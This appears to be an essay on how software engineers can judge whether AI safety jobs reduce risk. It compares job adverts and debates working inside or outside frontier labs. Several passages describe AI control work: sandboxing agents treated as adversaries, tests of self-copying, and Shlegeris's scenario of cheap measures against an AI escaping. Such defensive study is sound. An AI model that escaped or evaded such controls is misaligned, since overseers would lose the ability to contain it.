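# Career choice in AI safety: how a software engineer can tell whether a job reduces risk or serves another goal

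## What safety engineering is, and which goals lie next to it

AI safety is the field of research and engineering that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Much of its daily work is ordinary software engineering. Engineers build platforms for testing AI models, tools for monitoring models in public use, and barriers that isolate experiments from other computers. Their employers include frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models, as well as nonprofit laboratories, government institutes and start-ups that sell safety tools.

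A software engineer who wants to reduce the risks from AI can therefore choose among many jobs, but job titles are a poor guide to which ones do that. Some jobs with "safety" in the title consist largely of preventing fraud or making a product reliable enough to sell, while some that keep safety research running don't mention safety in the title. It helps to start with what people in these jobs build.

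### What the engineers build

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or copy itself to a new server. Running one takes a lot of software. The model often works as an agent, which means a program carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results and lets it continue for many steps. The evaluation platform has to start the machines, connect the model, record each step and score the outcome. One such job is the AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer*, in a research team inside the UK government. Engineers there maintain Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, and may have to debug it during a test because a company has changed its programming interface.

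METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies whether frontier models pose a significant threat to humanity, also runs Inspect, through its own wrapper, Hawk. It wants an infrastructure engineer with eight years of cloud experience to keep many thousands of containers (isolated software processes) running at once, manage staff accounts and answer technical support questions. Familiarity with AI safety is only a "nice to have", so an experienced engineer can have a fairly direct route in.

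Agents that write and run their own code need a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps mistakes and attacks from spreading. The AI Security Institute's engineers write sandbox plugins for Inspect. At METR, a security engineer works on sandboxing agents and on access control for both people and agents. METR expects pressure from "external actors and internal agents", so it treats the AI systems on its own machines as possible adversaries.

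Security engineers also protect model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* role, a software engineer builds systems that isolate environments, manage secret keys, and check that software has not changed on its way from its author to the machine that runs it. The engineer need not be a career security specialist. The institute has access to several frontier models before their release, so a breach there could also harm its partners.

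Once a model is public, the work shifts to monitoring. An engineer in Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* role builds systems that detect unwanted behaviour among business customers, trigger automatic enforcement and send doubtful cases to human analysts. Researchers then use the patterns of abuse to train the next model to resist misuse. Detection depends on misuse classifiers, models that sort requests or answers into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* role involves training such models. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* role involves similar work on platforms that measure risk, enforce safeguards and improve how models behave in production.

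Interpretability researchers try to work out what computations take place inside a neural network, and they depend on tools to do it. The projects in Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Interpretability* include Garcon, which lets a researcher inspect a large model's internals from an ordinary notebook, and a pipeline that collects and shuffles petabytes of activations, the intermediate values a network computes. Anthropic told candidates that it considered mechanistic understanding the most robust way to make advanced systems safe. The team also has a joint project on model architectures with Pretraining, the group responsible for the first and largest stage of training.

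Similar tools can reach quite different users. Goodfire, a company with more than $200 million in backing, hires product engineers to turn interpretability research into tools that customers can use to train, debug and deploy their own models. Transluce, a nonprofit advertising a *Research Engineer* post, builds tools for overseeing AI systems. It also contributes to regulation as the main developer of evaluations of harmful manipulation for the EU AI Office.

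The last category is the training and serving systems that all teams share. Anthropic's *Senior/Staff Software Engineer, Inference* concerns inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Anthropic gives the team a "dual mandate" to serve rapid customer growth efficiently and to supply the infrastructure its scientists use to develop next-generation models. Neither is a safety goal, though safety researchers presumably benefit too, because the same processors also run research and experimental work.

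Salaries overlap too much to distinguish most of these jobs. Anthropic offers $300,000 to $485,000 for the inference post and $320,000 to $485,000 for its *Staff Software Engineer, Safeguards* post (2026). METR pays roughly $286,000 to $429,000, without equity, and Transluce pays $250,000 to $500,000. The AI Security Institute, a government body, pays much less, with most offers between £65,000 and £145,000.

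### What different people mean by safety

For one group, safety means preventing a catastrophe. *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists loss of control and extreme power concentration among the world's core problems, and catastrophic misuse of AI among its emerging priorities. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early technical statement of the group's outlook, explicitly sets aside many other safety and social issues and does not try to show that an existential catastrophe is likely. It argues that the subject deserves attention because such a catastrophe seems physically possible and potentially very important, and technical research agendas had hardly discussed it. People in this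 group often add that a society can learn from most accidents but not from one it does not survive.

A second group works on harms that AI systems cause now, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy, fraud and abusive content. Its reasons are just as serious. The victims already exist, engineers can observe whether a remedy helps them, and the case for the work doesn't depend on forecasts about future machines. Several jobs with "safety" in the title are mainly this kind of work. OpenAI has advertised for a "Software Engineer, AI Safety" to build up trust and safety, the industry's term for keeping abuse off a platform. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* post on its Imagine Safety team calls for a background in content moderation and close work with product teams to make the experience "delightful yet responsible".

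Safety can also mean reliability. A reliable system does what its makers specified, even when the input is noisy or unlike anything in its training. This is the oldest sense of the word in engineering, and it doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. A braking system that works only most of the time is unsafe. Customers also pay for reliability, which is why the same team can easily pursue both reliability and commercial goals. For its job in API Safety, which concerns the interface outside developers use to access its models, OpenAI asks for "product judgment and developer empathy" and treats experience in abuse prevention as a strong plus.

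In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make the best-documented argument for keeping all of this under one name. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, added papers by following citations, and narrowed some 2,800 results to 383 papers on safe AI. They sorted these into eight groups by the kind of risk each paper addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data that makes a classifier fail. The second largest dealt with lack of monitoring and included work on opaque models and on privacy. The smallest, undesirable behaviour, held the papers that discuss existential risk directly.

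Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude from this that AI safety continues the older safety engineering of fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that treating AI safety as a synonym for existential risk excludes people who care about safe systems for other reasons, misleads the public about the field, and encourages those who doubt the catastrophic forecasts to resist safety measures altogether. They do not dismiss existential risk, and they point out that properties such as corrigibility (how readily a system lets people correct it) and resistance to deliberate attack matter in both the short and long term.

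The count has several limits. The search terms included "robust", which probably drew in many papers on noisy data, although the reviewers kept only those with a stated safety motive. They covered few preprints and none of the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. Work on systems whose goals diverge from human preferences also appears under "lack of control enforcement", so the smallest category understates the amount of research relevant to loss of control. The review does show that an employer who calls reliability work "safety" is using the word in a well-established way. An engineer who meant something else by it has not necessarily been misled, but does need to ask what the employer means.

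An adjacent goal resembles safety or overlaps with it, but is not the reduction of the risk that a particular engineer cares about. Common examples are product reliability, legal compliance and brand protection. Calling a goal adjacent describes its relation to that risk and doesn't imply a low opinion of the goal. A classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons is close to the central problem for an engineer who fears an engineered pandemic. It is adjacent for one who fears loss of control, because a filter on human requests does little about a model that pursues its own aims. For someone who wants to stop discrimination in lending, both the classifier and METR's tests of whether a model can copy itself are adjacent.

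### Four terms for comparing jobs

A *risk pathway* is the chain of events by which a specific harm would come about, together with the link that a project is meant to break. In a simple pathway for misuse, a person wants to make a weapon, gets access to a capable model, receives help that was hard to find elsewhere, and goes undetected. A classifier acts on the third link and monitoring on the fourth. In one pathway for loss of control, a model acquires a dangerous tendency, no test reveals it, the company releases the model, and people find the problem only when they can no longer contain it. An evaluation platform could break the second link, provided that someone with the power to delay the release acts on the result. Writing out the pathway is useful mainly because it exposes such conditions.

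*Direction of the work.* Many projects both reduce risk and speed up AI progress, so their direction depends on which effect is larger. Work is called capabilities work if its main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or to bring more powerful ones sooner. The inference job looks like capabilities work. Interpretability is harder to place, since a tool that exposes a dangerous tendency may also show a training team how to build a better model. Researchers who compared safety benchmarks with general ability have studied one version of this problem, called safetywashing, in which capability gains or ordinary product work are presented as progress on safety.

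The *counterfactual value* of taking a job is the difference between what happens if the engineer accepts and what happens if they decline. This differs from the value of the job's output. Counterfactual value may be small even when the work is excellent, because an equally good candidate would otherwise take the job. It may be large if the post would otherwise stay empty for a year.

A job also builds an engineer's *career capital*, the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that make later work more effective. An engineer with six years in ordinary cloud infrastructure might reasonably stay for two more to reach the eight that METR's advert requires, and then apply there. How much those two years help reduce risk depends largely on whether the engineer later makes the move.

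### Two safeguards engineers

Anthropic uses the name Safeguards for much of its work on misuse, and two of its posts show how much jobs under that name can differ.

In Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals* role, the engineer tests an AI agent that searches real traffic for misuse of the company's model, Claude. The test cases represent cyber attacks, biological weapons and influence operations. The engineer measures recall (the share of real abuse that the agent catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct), and builds the tests into a pipeline that runs whenever the agent, its instructions or the underlying model changes. Anthropic uses the agent's findings in enforcement and in decisions about launching models. The job bears directly on catastrophic misuse because the engineer looks for cases where the agent would miss someone making a weapon.

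Anthropic's job post *Software Engineer, Account Abuse* describes a team that wants to allocate computing capacity fairly, keep it from bad actors and prevent them from coming back. The engineer gathers signals from across the company's systems, connects outside data vendors and investigates suspicious accounts. An earlier post for a management role, *Safeguards Account Abuse Lead* (2025), places this work under Safeguards and is more explicit about its purpose, which includes preventing financial abuse, complying with payment requirements and ensuring "sustainable growth". Someone who uses stolen cards to get free computing time harms the company and its customers but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

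Both engineers could truthfully say that they work on safeguards at a frontier AI company. The second job has a safety purpose as well as a commercial one, because banning a dangerous user achieves little if the same person can open a new account, and preventing that is part of the account abuse team's task. The first job includes building training environments that make Claude a better investigator, and some of that skill might carry over to other long tasks. How much either job reduces catastrophic risk depends on how much time the engineer spends on each of these duties, which the adverts don't specify.

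Sometimes the aims cannot be separated. Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer, Cloud Inference Safeguards* gets misuse detection running in partner cloud companies' data centres while keeping promises to business customers about privacy and where their data may go. Anthropic tells candidates that this work will determine whether it can ship frontier models on those platforms at its usual safety standard. Success would improve monitoring and also increase sales of the models. An engineer who thinks the models would reach those platforms anyway will see a clear gain in safety, but one who thinks Anthropic would otherwise hold them back has to count the extra deployment as an effect of the job.

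Jobs outside the companies don't have that tension. The AI Security Institute promises its staff freedom from product pressure, and in several of its October 2026 openings the risk appeared in the job title or team name, such as a senior software engineer for chemical and biological risks. But even when a job is tied to a specific risk, a government or company may not act on what the engineer's tools find.

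### The three questions

The choice between such jobs turns on three questions:

1. **Would it happen anyway?** A frontier company will probably build fraud detection whoever applies, because fraud costs it money. A small nonprofit's evaluation platform may depend much more on who is willing to maintain it.
2. **Which way does it push?** The engineer has to set the link that a project breaks against any help it gives to building or spreading more powerful systems. People who agree on every fact about a project can still disagree here, if they fear different harms or expect different things from faster progress.
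3. **Can one tell?** A candidate sees an advert, some interviews and whatever the employer has published. The facts that matter most, such as whether a bad test result has ever delayed a release, may be confidential or may not exist yet.

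## The case for working inside a frontier AI company

Two separate arguments favour a job at a frontier AI company. The first applies only to jobs aimed directly at a risk, such as protecting model weights or testing models for dangerous abilities, and it can hold even if the company as a whole does harm. The second applies to every job at the most careful company, including infrastructure and product work, because helping that company succeed also gives it more influence over how its rivals build AI. An engineer can accept one argument and reject the other, and for some jobs they lead to opposite conclusions.

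### Jobs aimed directly at a risk

The best-known guide to the narrower argument is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the organisation revised heavily in August 2024. It draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours regards as experts, and it recommends four kinds of work inside the companies:

- technical safety research and engineering, including interpretability, threat modelling and alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend);
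- some research and advocacy on how society should govern AI;
- designing and running the company's procedures for releasing models safely, such as a responsible scaling policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities;
- information security, for example keeping thieves away from model weights.

These jobs address what 80,000 Hours sees as some of the biggest sources of catastrophic risk. Nobody has an alignment method that clearly scales to very powerful systems, the policies meant to contain the danger could fail, and thieves or malicious users could get hold of the models. 80,000 Hours argues that someone working on one of these problems can therefore reduce risk, even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall.

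The main reason to do this work inside a company is access to stronger models, more computing power, better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators than outsiders have. This access matters most for research on behaviour that appears only in the newest models. People who write release procedures also work alongside the colleagues who will have to follow them. The companies struggle to fill these posts, which can require years of experience and a detailed understanding of both the risks and the technology.

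80,000 Hours thinks the vast majority of jobs at frontier AI companies mainly help the company succeed and bring transformative AI sooner. It advises readers to avoid research and engineering that makes models more powerful, whether through larger scale or through better architectures, optimisers or hardware. It gives the same advice about business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, human resources, sales and operations.

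There are exceptions. An operations job that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company may well do good. Someone who trusts a company's leadership and structure enough to "feel awesome" about its effect on the world may reasonably take any of the discouraged jobs. The broader argument for working inside a frontier company starts from that trust.

General software engineering appears on neither list, so an engineer has to classify each job by its duties. Of the Anthropic jobs described earlier, the one testing a misuse-detecting agent fits the recommended list, the inference job fits the discouraged list, and the account abuse job falls somewhere between. Security work is the easiest to justify for an engineer who distrusts the employer, because 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is.

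80,000 Hours discloses a connection to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. By default, 80,000 Hours still advises against taking most jobs at every frontier company, including Anthropic.

### Joining without trusting the plan

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that investigated how advanced AI might go wrong. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the specification of how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) defends the move while taking a very dark view of the whole industry.

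Carlsmith thinks there is at least a ten per cent chance that the technology these companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The most promising plan he knows of amounts to getting lucky or having less powerful AI systems solve the safety problem very quickly, while people increasingly struggle to check their work. He believes a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid every company from trying to build it.

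Carlsmith thinks helping a frontier company can be justified because some developers appear ready to race ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic would not end the race by shutting down alone. A frontier company can also do some useful things better than outsiders can. It can study alignment on the strongest models and share the results, demonstrate frightening behaviour to the public, set an example in testing for danger, and support regulation or a coordinated pause. Carlsmith tentatively estimates that these opportunities outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race. He feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that a fair comparison must include what the company's staff would be doing instead.

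The decision to join doesn't depend on that estimate. Carlsmith says people should expect, as a first guess, to strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, so a harmful institution is usually a bad place to work. But one person's project can do enough good to outweigh this, and Carlsmith believes it does for several safety researchers he knows at institutions he considers worse than Anthropic. This is the purest form of the narrower argument, because the case for taking the job rests on the project even if the employer is harmful.

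Carlsmith also raises an objection to his own project. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their specification, in which case a better specification would not address the main source of risk. He gives the objection some weight but still thinks the work is worth trying, partly because he expects to learn a lot from seeing frontier development up close after years of writing about it from a distance. He accepted company equity for the time being, despite the conflict of interest.

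Much of this is particular to Carlsmith, who spent years writing about the values of artificial minds before receiving an offer to help shape them. A software engineer needs a separate reason to think a given job fits them as well. A warning in one of his footnotes is more useful to engineers. Carlsmith says he is wary of any story about impact that needs Anthropic to act at a large cost to its business. That warning would count against building an evaluation that helps only if the company then cancels a lucrative release, but not against building a monitoring system that the company will run because it is cheap.

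He is also uneasy that Anthropic already employs so much of the field's talent. He joined anyway because he judged that his kind of work would go notably better there than elsewhere. An engineer who could do similar work at several companies can't give that reason for adding to the concentration.

### Ten people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops ways to keep an AI system from doing serious damage even if it tries to. His *Ten people on the inside* (2025) describes a company in a great hurry that claims to care about AI risk but does little about misalignment. Ten of its employees are seriously worried. They can start their own projects because the company is informal, but they have little political capital, so they have to make sure the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them.

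The ten employees can collect evidence of danger to try to win more support. They can do alignment research to try to produce a model they would be as comfortable as possible deferring to. Or they can install measures that make an AI system less likely to escape or cause some other large problem, which is the option Shlegeris has thought about most. These measures have to be cheap. They also can't slow down colleagues, who would get them removed. A complicated system is acceptable as long as the ten handle the complexity themselves, and Shlegeris thinks many of the techniques Redwood studies allow this.

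Outsiders can help by developing techniques in advance that a small team could implement on a small budget. If one careless company is clearly ahead, its more careful rivals should perhaps focus on safety research that the leader can adopt. If several careless companies are about equally advanced, staff who are worried about safety should try to stop their own employer from causing a catastrophe and leave research for the public good to people elsewhere.

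Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team of ten with 3% of the company's computing power, a figure readers disputed in the comments. A company like this might have around 1,000 researchers, so the ten would make up 1% of them. One commenter, who had persuaded Shlegeris to go above 1%, argued that many of the team's requests, such as monitoring how staff use models internally, would seem sensible to managers for other reasons. Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, also started from 1% but went down to about 0.3%, because he thought the team wouldn't need much computing power and the company would value its work less than that of its other researchers. Another commenter said 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised, and then withdrawn from, its superalignment team, which worked on controlling far more capable systems.

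The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but Rohin did not think this mattered much, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main objection was that almost anything useful the team did would disturb other people's work, because production systems are complicated, the companies that run them are under many constraints, and even getting information means bothering someone. He later allowed an exception for asynchronous monitoring, in which software records what AI systems do inside the company and the team reviews the records afterwards. One reply to his objection was that Google's systems are more complicated than most and that the ten people would mainly be working on internal uses of AI.

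All of these numbers are guesses about an imaginary company. The argument about disruption is more informative for a software engineer, because adding a monitoring service to a busy system without disrupting anyone's work is more an infrastructure problem than a research problem. The commenters also largely agreed that the team's success depends on who is in it. Ten persistent employees with some political skill might achieve a good deal, while ten safety researchers picked at random probably would not. Others worried that the company would compartmentalize information, forbid the team from publishing evidence of danger, or stop hiring people who are concerned about misalignment.

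One participant, who often talks to people thinking of leaving AI companies, usually advises them to stay if the company has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. The participant made an exception for Anthropic because many people there would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place, so one more adds much less. Anthropic may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use. This reasoning suggests that an engineer whose strength is getting safeguards installed would reduce risk more at a less careful company.

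The narrower argument holds only if several things are true of the particular job. Its duties must stay focused on reducing the risk. An engineer cannot assume they will, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles. Inside access must also improve the work, as it might for tests on unreleased models but hardly would for a general-purpose open-source tool. The company must tolerate the result of the work and leave it in place. Finally, the reduction in risk must outweigh any contribution the project makes to faster development. The company does not have to be good, or even better than its competitors, for the argument to hold.

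### Any job at the most careful company

The broader argument for working at a frontier company starts from the premise that several companies will build powerful AI whatever any one of them does, and that how dangerous it is depends on how they build it. A careful company among the leaders can change how the others behave. To have that influence, it needs excellent models and a strong business, which depend on the engineers who keep its servers running and its products working. On this view, an inference engineer also reduces risk, though indirectly.

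Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out the company's version. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls it a "middle way" between building the technology recklessly fast and leaving it to authoritarian powers. The company tries to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how this "Race to the Top" is supposed to work:

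- Rivals can adopt safety techniques once the company has published them.
- Responsible practices attract good recruits, and rivals copy the practices to compete for them. Amodei asks candidates who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he reports, those companies almost always take much more interest in it.
- Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

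The mechanism works best for a leading company, according to Amodei, because a leader has more influence over the others. A leader also has more to offer in a negotiation. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like its employees have, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps across the industry. A company far behind could have made the same commitment, but its rivals would have had less reason to care.

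There is some evidence that companies copy each other in this way. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in the summer of 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar frameworks over the following year. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced the other two. The timing is consistent with this, but all three companies faced growing public concern about AI then and might have written such policies anyway. Amodei's evidence about recruits is weaker because it consists of one chief executive's impressions of how competitors reacted.

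Amodei defends the company but does not argue that every job in it is good for the world. 80,000 Hours goes further, arguing that if a company is responsible enough to use its position to reduce risk while staying at the frontier, supporting it in general would be very helpful, even from a job with no special focus on risk. Such a company could use early, safe systems to strengthen security, warn credibly of danger in its own models, share techniques with competitors, or merge with a dangerous project to gain control over it. 80,000 Hours calls this balance a tightrope and leaves readers to judge whether any company is achieving it.

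The drawback is that a company has to build very capable models to lead. Amodei accepts this and says that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and points to occasions when it gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

### The reply from a former infrastructure lead

Shaya Zarkesh had the kind of job that the broader argument recommends. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research how to train models to use computers, and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He left around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argues that the belief in staying ahead has damaging effects of its own.

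Zarkesh reasons that if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, altruistic people have a strong motive to keep it ahead and can more easily justify compromises on safety that serve that end. He was gradually disturbed by how much it took to get the company to make a decision that might cause it to fall behind. He sees the effect of this motive in how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to regard progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause its own progress under certain conditions.

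Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up the AI race considerably by pushing the frontier forward itself, pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and helping Chinese developers, who can train their models on outputs from Anthropic's models.

Zarkesh worries more about the effect on cooperation. Anthropic justifies pushing ahead largely on the grounds that it does not trust anyone else to lead, which gives it a standing incentive to think badly of its rivals. The more charitably its staff view OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own acceleration on safety grounds. Individuals who have built their identity around doing good are under the same pressure, and Zarkesh says he did not realize how much of his own reasoning was motivated until he had left.

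Zarkesh's main example is the effort to agree to slow development. OpenAI had recently published figures on how well its models predict text before their later stages of training, which frontier companies usually guard closely. Zarkesh took this as a real offer of good faith and a possible basis for measuring and limiting progress. He grants that OpenAI may expect to benefit from that particular measure and that it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. But every alternative also has flaws and affects each company differently, so a company that distrusts its rivals will always find a reasonable objection to any proposal. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports his conclusion that Anthropic's approach may have little effect on its rivals without trust and cooperation.

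Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a lot of credit. He thinks it selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He praises its precedents for safety and transparency, its alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation, and how much it has raised awareness of the risks. He considers several recent steps real sacrifices: bringing in outside evaluators, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and delaying its next large training run. He still wants Anthropic to use its position, which he calls extraordinary, and asks his former colleagues to question the beliefs that got it there.

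The letter deserves weight as testimony about how people inside Anthropic reason, because Zarkesh saw that reasoning for almost two years and had been proud of his own part. It is weaker evidence of the company's net effect, because we can't tell from one employee's career how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, and so how much it accelerated the race.

### How careful the leader has to be, and how far ahead

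Zarkesh and Amodei agree that a leading company speeds up the field. They disagree about whether its influence makes up for that, which depends largely on how much more careful it is than the company that would otherwise lead. That difference in caution may be shrinking. In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A defender of Anthropic can take this as a sign that the race to the top is working. But if the rivals now share many of Anthropic's concerns, it also matters less which of them leads, and an engineer does less good by helping Anthropic stay ahead.

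The case also depends on a careful company staying careful as the stakes rise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Someone who takes a product job at Anthropic because of the broader argument is betting that the company will still accept large losses for safety once it answers to outside shareholders.

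The leader's advantage may also be too short to improve safety much directly. The gap between the leading US companies is usually a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) concludes that this probably requires an international agreement, because no American company or government could wait that long alone without losing the lead. If Lifland is right, an infrastructure engineer at the most careful company helps mainly to the extent that the company uses its standing to bring about such an agreement.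 Zarkesh thinks this is where the company's distrust of rivals and of China has done the most harm.

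## The case for working on AI risk outside the frontier companies

If reducing the risk depends on an agreement to slow down, an engineer may do more to bring about that agreement from outside the companies than by helping one of them lead. Some people go further and advise engineers to avoid the companies altogether. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, posted on 11 June 2025, Joe Rogero says that several promising software engineers have asked him whether to take such a job, and that his answer is always no. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, hosts the essay on its website.

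### A refusal written for software engineers

Rogero says frontier companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable and brings superhuman machines sooner. He believes no company is on track to align such machines. He argues that until someone can do so reliably, capabilities research brings human extinction closer, and helping with it is a grave mistake.

Many applicants intend to do only safety work, and Rogero doesn't expect managers to force them onto other projects. But he thinks most safety work at these companies makes further scaling possible, or serves as an excuse for it, while leaving the hard problems unsolved. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model on those choices. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, which became a breakthrough in making chatbots marketable.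 Tests for dangerous abilities can also help a company make its models more capable if it treats the scores as targets for its next product.

Rogero then answers five arguments for joining. One is that the companies have the models, computing power and talented staff for alignment research. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark work, including much of the world's interpretability research, but considers it too little and too late. He doesn't expect one more researcher to improve the odds much. He also warns that a confidentiality agreement may stop a researcher from taking an important discovery elsewhere. An applicant can check the contract for such an agreement. The rest of his answer depends on his premise that the companies will build superhuman systems before they learn to align them.

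His doubts about whistleblowing don't depend on that premise. He expects companies to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff and to move known whistleblowers away from sensitive research, so that each person can blow the whistle only once. Evidence that alarms an insider may also fail to persuade outsiders, which tempts the insider to wait too long. A resignation in September 2026 tested some of these predictions.

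Others hope to steer a company from within. A newcomer would have to gain influence without adopting the company's outlook, push against its economic incentives, and survive the backlash. Rogero points out that many safety-focused people left OpenAI, and concludes that the incentives have already won. The departures are evidence for this, but mostly about one company, and employees have since had some success acting together. In July 2026 more than 1,300 staff at frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response. But OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Even this limited influence took more than a thousand insiders, some very senior, so a new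 hire shouldn't expect to achieve the same alone.

Rogero used to accept that a frontier company was the best place to gain experience. A colleague then pointed out that anyone good enough to be a machine learning researcher there could probably already do good research elsewhere. Rogero adds that turnover is high and mentoring scarce. This reply is sensible for researchers but weaker for the software engineers he is addressing, because an engineer could get some of the cloud experience that METR requires by running a frontier company's servers.

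The last argument for joining a frontier company is "better me than someone else". According to Rogero, it rests on three assumptions. He grants that the engineer may be no better at capabilities work than the person the company would otherwise hire, but he doubts that the engineer would do more for safety. He rejects the third assumption, that the engineer has nothing more useful to do outside because policy is hopeless, since many policymakers are worried in private and the American public largely supports regulation. Whether the first assumption holds depends on how replaceable the engineer is, which varies from job to job.

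### What his readers answered

Several of the best objections came from readers who also take extinction seriously. One asked how anyone would align a powerful system if the company building it had no alignment researchers, since outside research is wasted unless someone inside applies it. Rogero answered that capabilities staff could probably apply a good enough method, and that Anthropic could not stop for long even if its alignment researchers advised against training the next model. His claim about capabilities staff seems too optimistic. In the careless company that Shlegeris imagines, management allows safeguards only because a few worried employees are willing to do all the work.

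Another reader accused him of selective fatalism, arguing that if the companies have even a 20% chance of creating an aligned superintelligence, someone who raises it to 20.01% has done an enormous amount of good. In reply, a third reader supposed that nonprofit researchers would have an 80% chance of solving the problem, given enough time. In that case, an engineer who raises a company's chance by 0.01 percentage points does net harm if the work also speeds up AI enough to lower the nonprofits' chance by more than 0.0025 points.

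That threshold is correct if either success would be enough and the two are independent. Call the company's chance *c* and the nonprofits' chance *n*. The chance that both fail is (1 − *c*)(1 − *n*). Raising *c* by a small amount Δ*c* reduces this by (1 − *n*)Δ*c*, and lowering *n* by Δ*n* increases it by (1 − *c*)Δ*n*. The two effects cancel when

Δ*n* = Δ*c* × (1 − *n*) / (1 − *c*) = 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.0025.

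If the nonprofits' chance were 5%, the threshold would be about 0.012 points, nearly five times as high. An engineer who expects little from outside research can therefore accept more acceleration, but still only up to a limit. Nobody in the exchange had an estimate of how much one engineer's work would lower the nonprofits' chance, and guesses could easily differ by far more than a factor of five.

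The reader who had complained of fatalism replied that only unrealistic numbers would make joining harmful. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about what successful alignment research would look like. The defender of the companies expected it to resemble ordinary deep learning, with researchers training models, watching closely how they behave and adjusting the training. The critic, who admitted to knowing more about corporate behaviour than the technical side, doubted that more of the same kind of work would solve problems it had helped to create. Research that resembles ordinary deep learning benefits greatly from a frontier company's resources, so this disagreement affects where an engineer should work.

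Part of Rogero's premise now has better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to do so. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* quotes the statement in full. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best, and he was still working there. Carlsmith had a similarly low opinion of every company's plan when he joined. Someone can therefore accept that the companies are failing and still take a job at one. Rogero's "always no" also requires that no single project inside a company could do enough good to outweigh its contribution to the race.

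### Two people who left Anthropic

Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon had worked on capabilities for three years, doing pretraining research first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a series of posts he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026).

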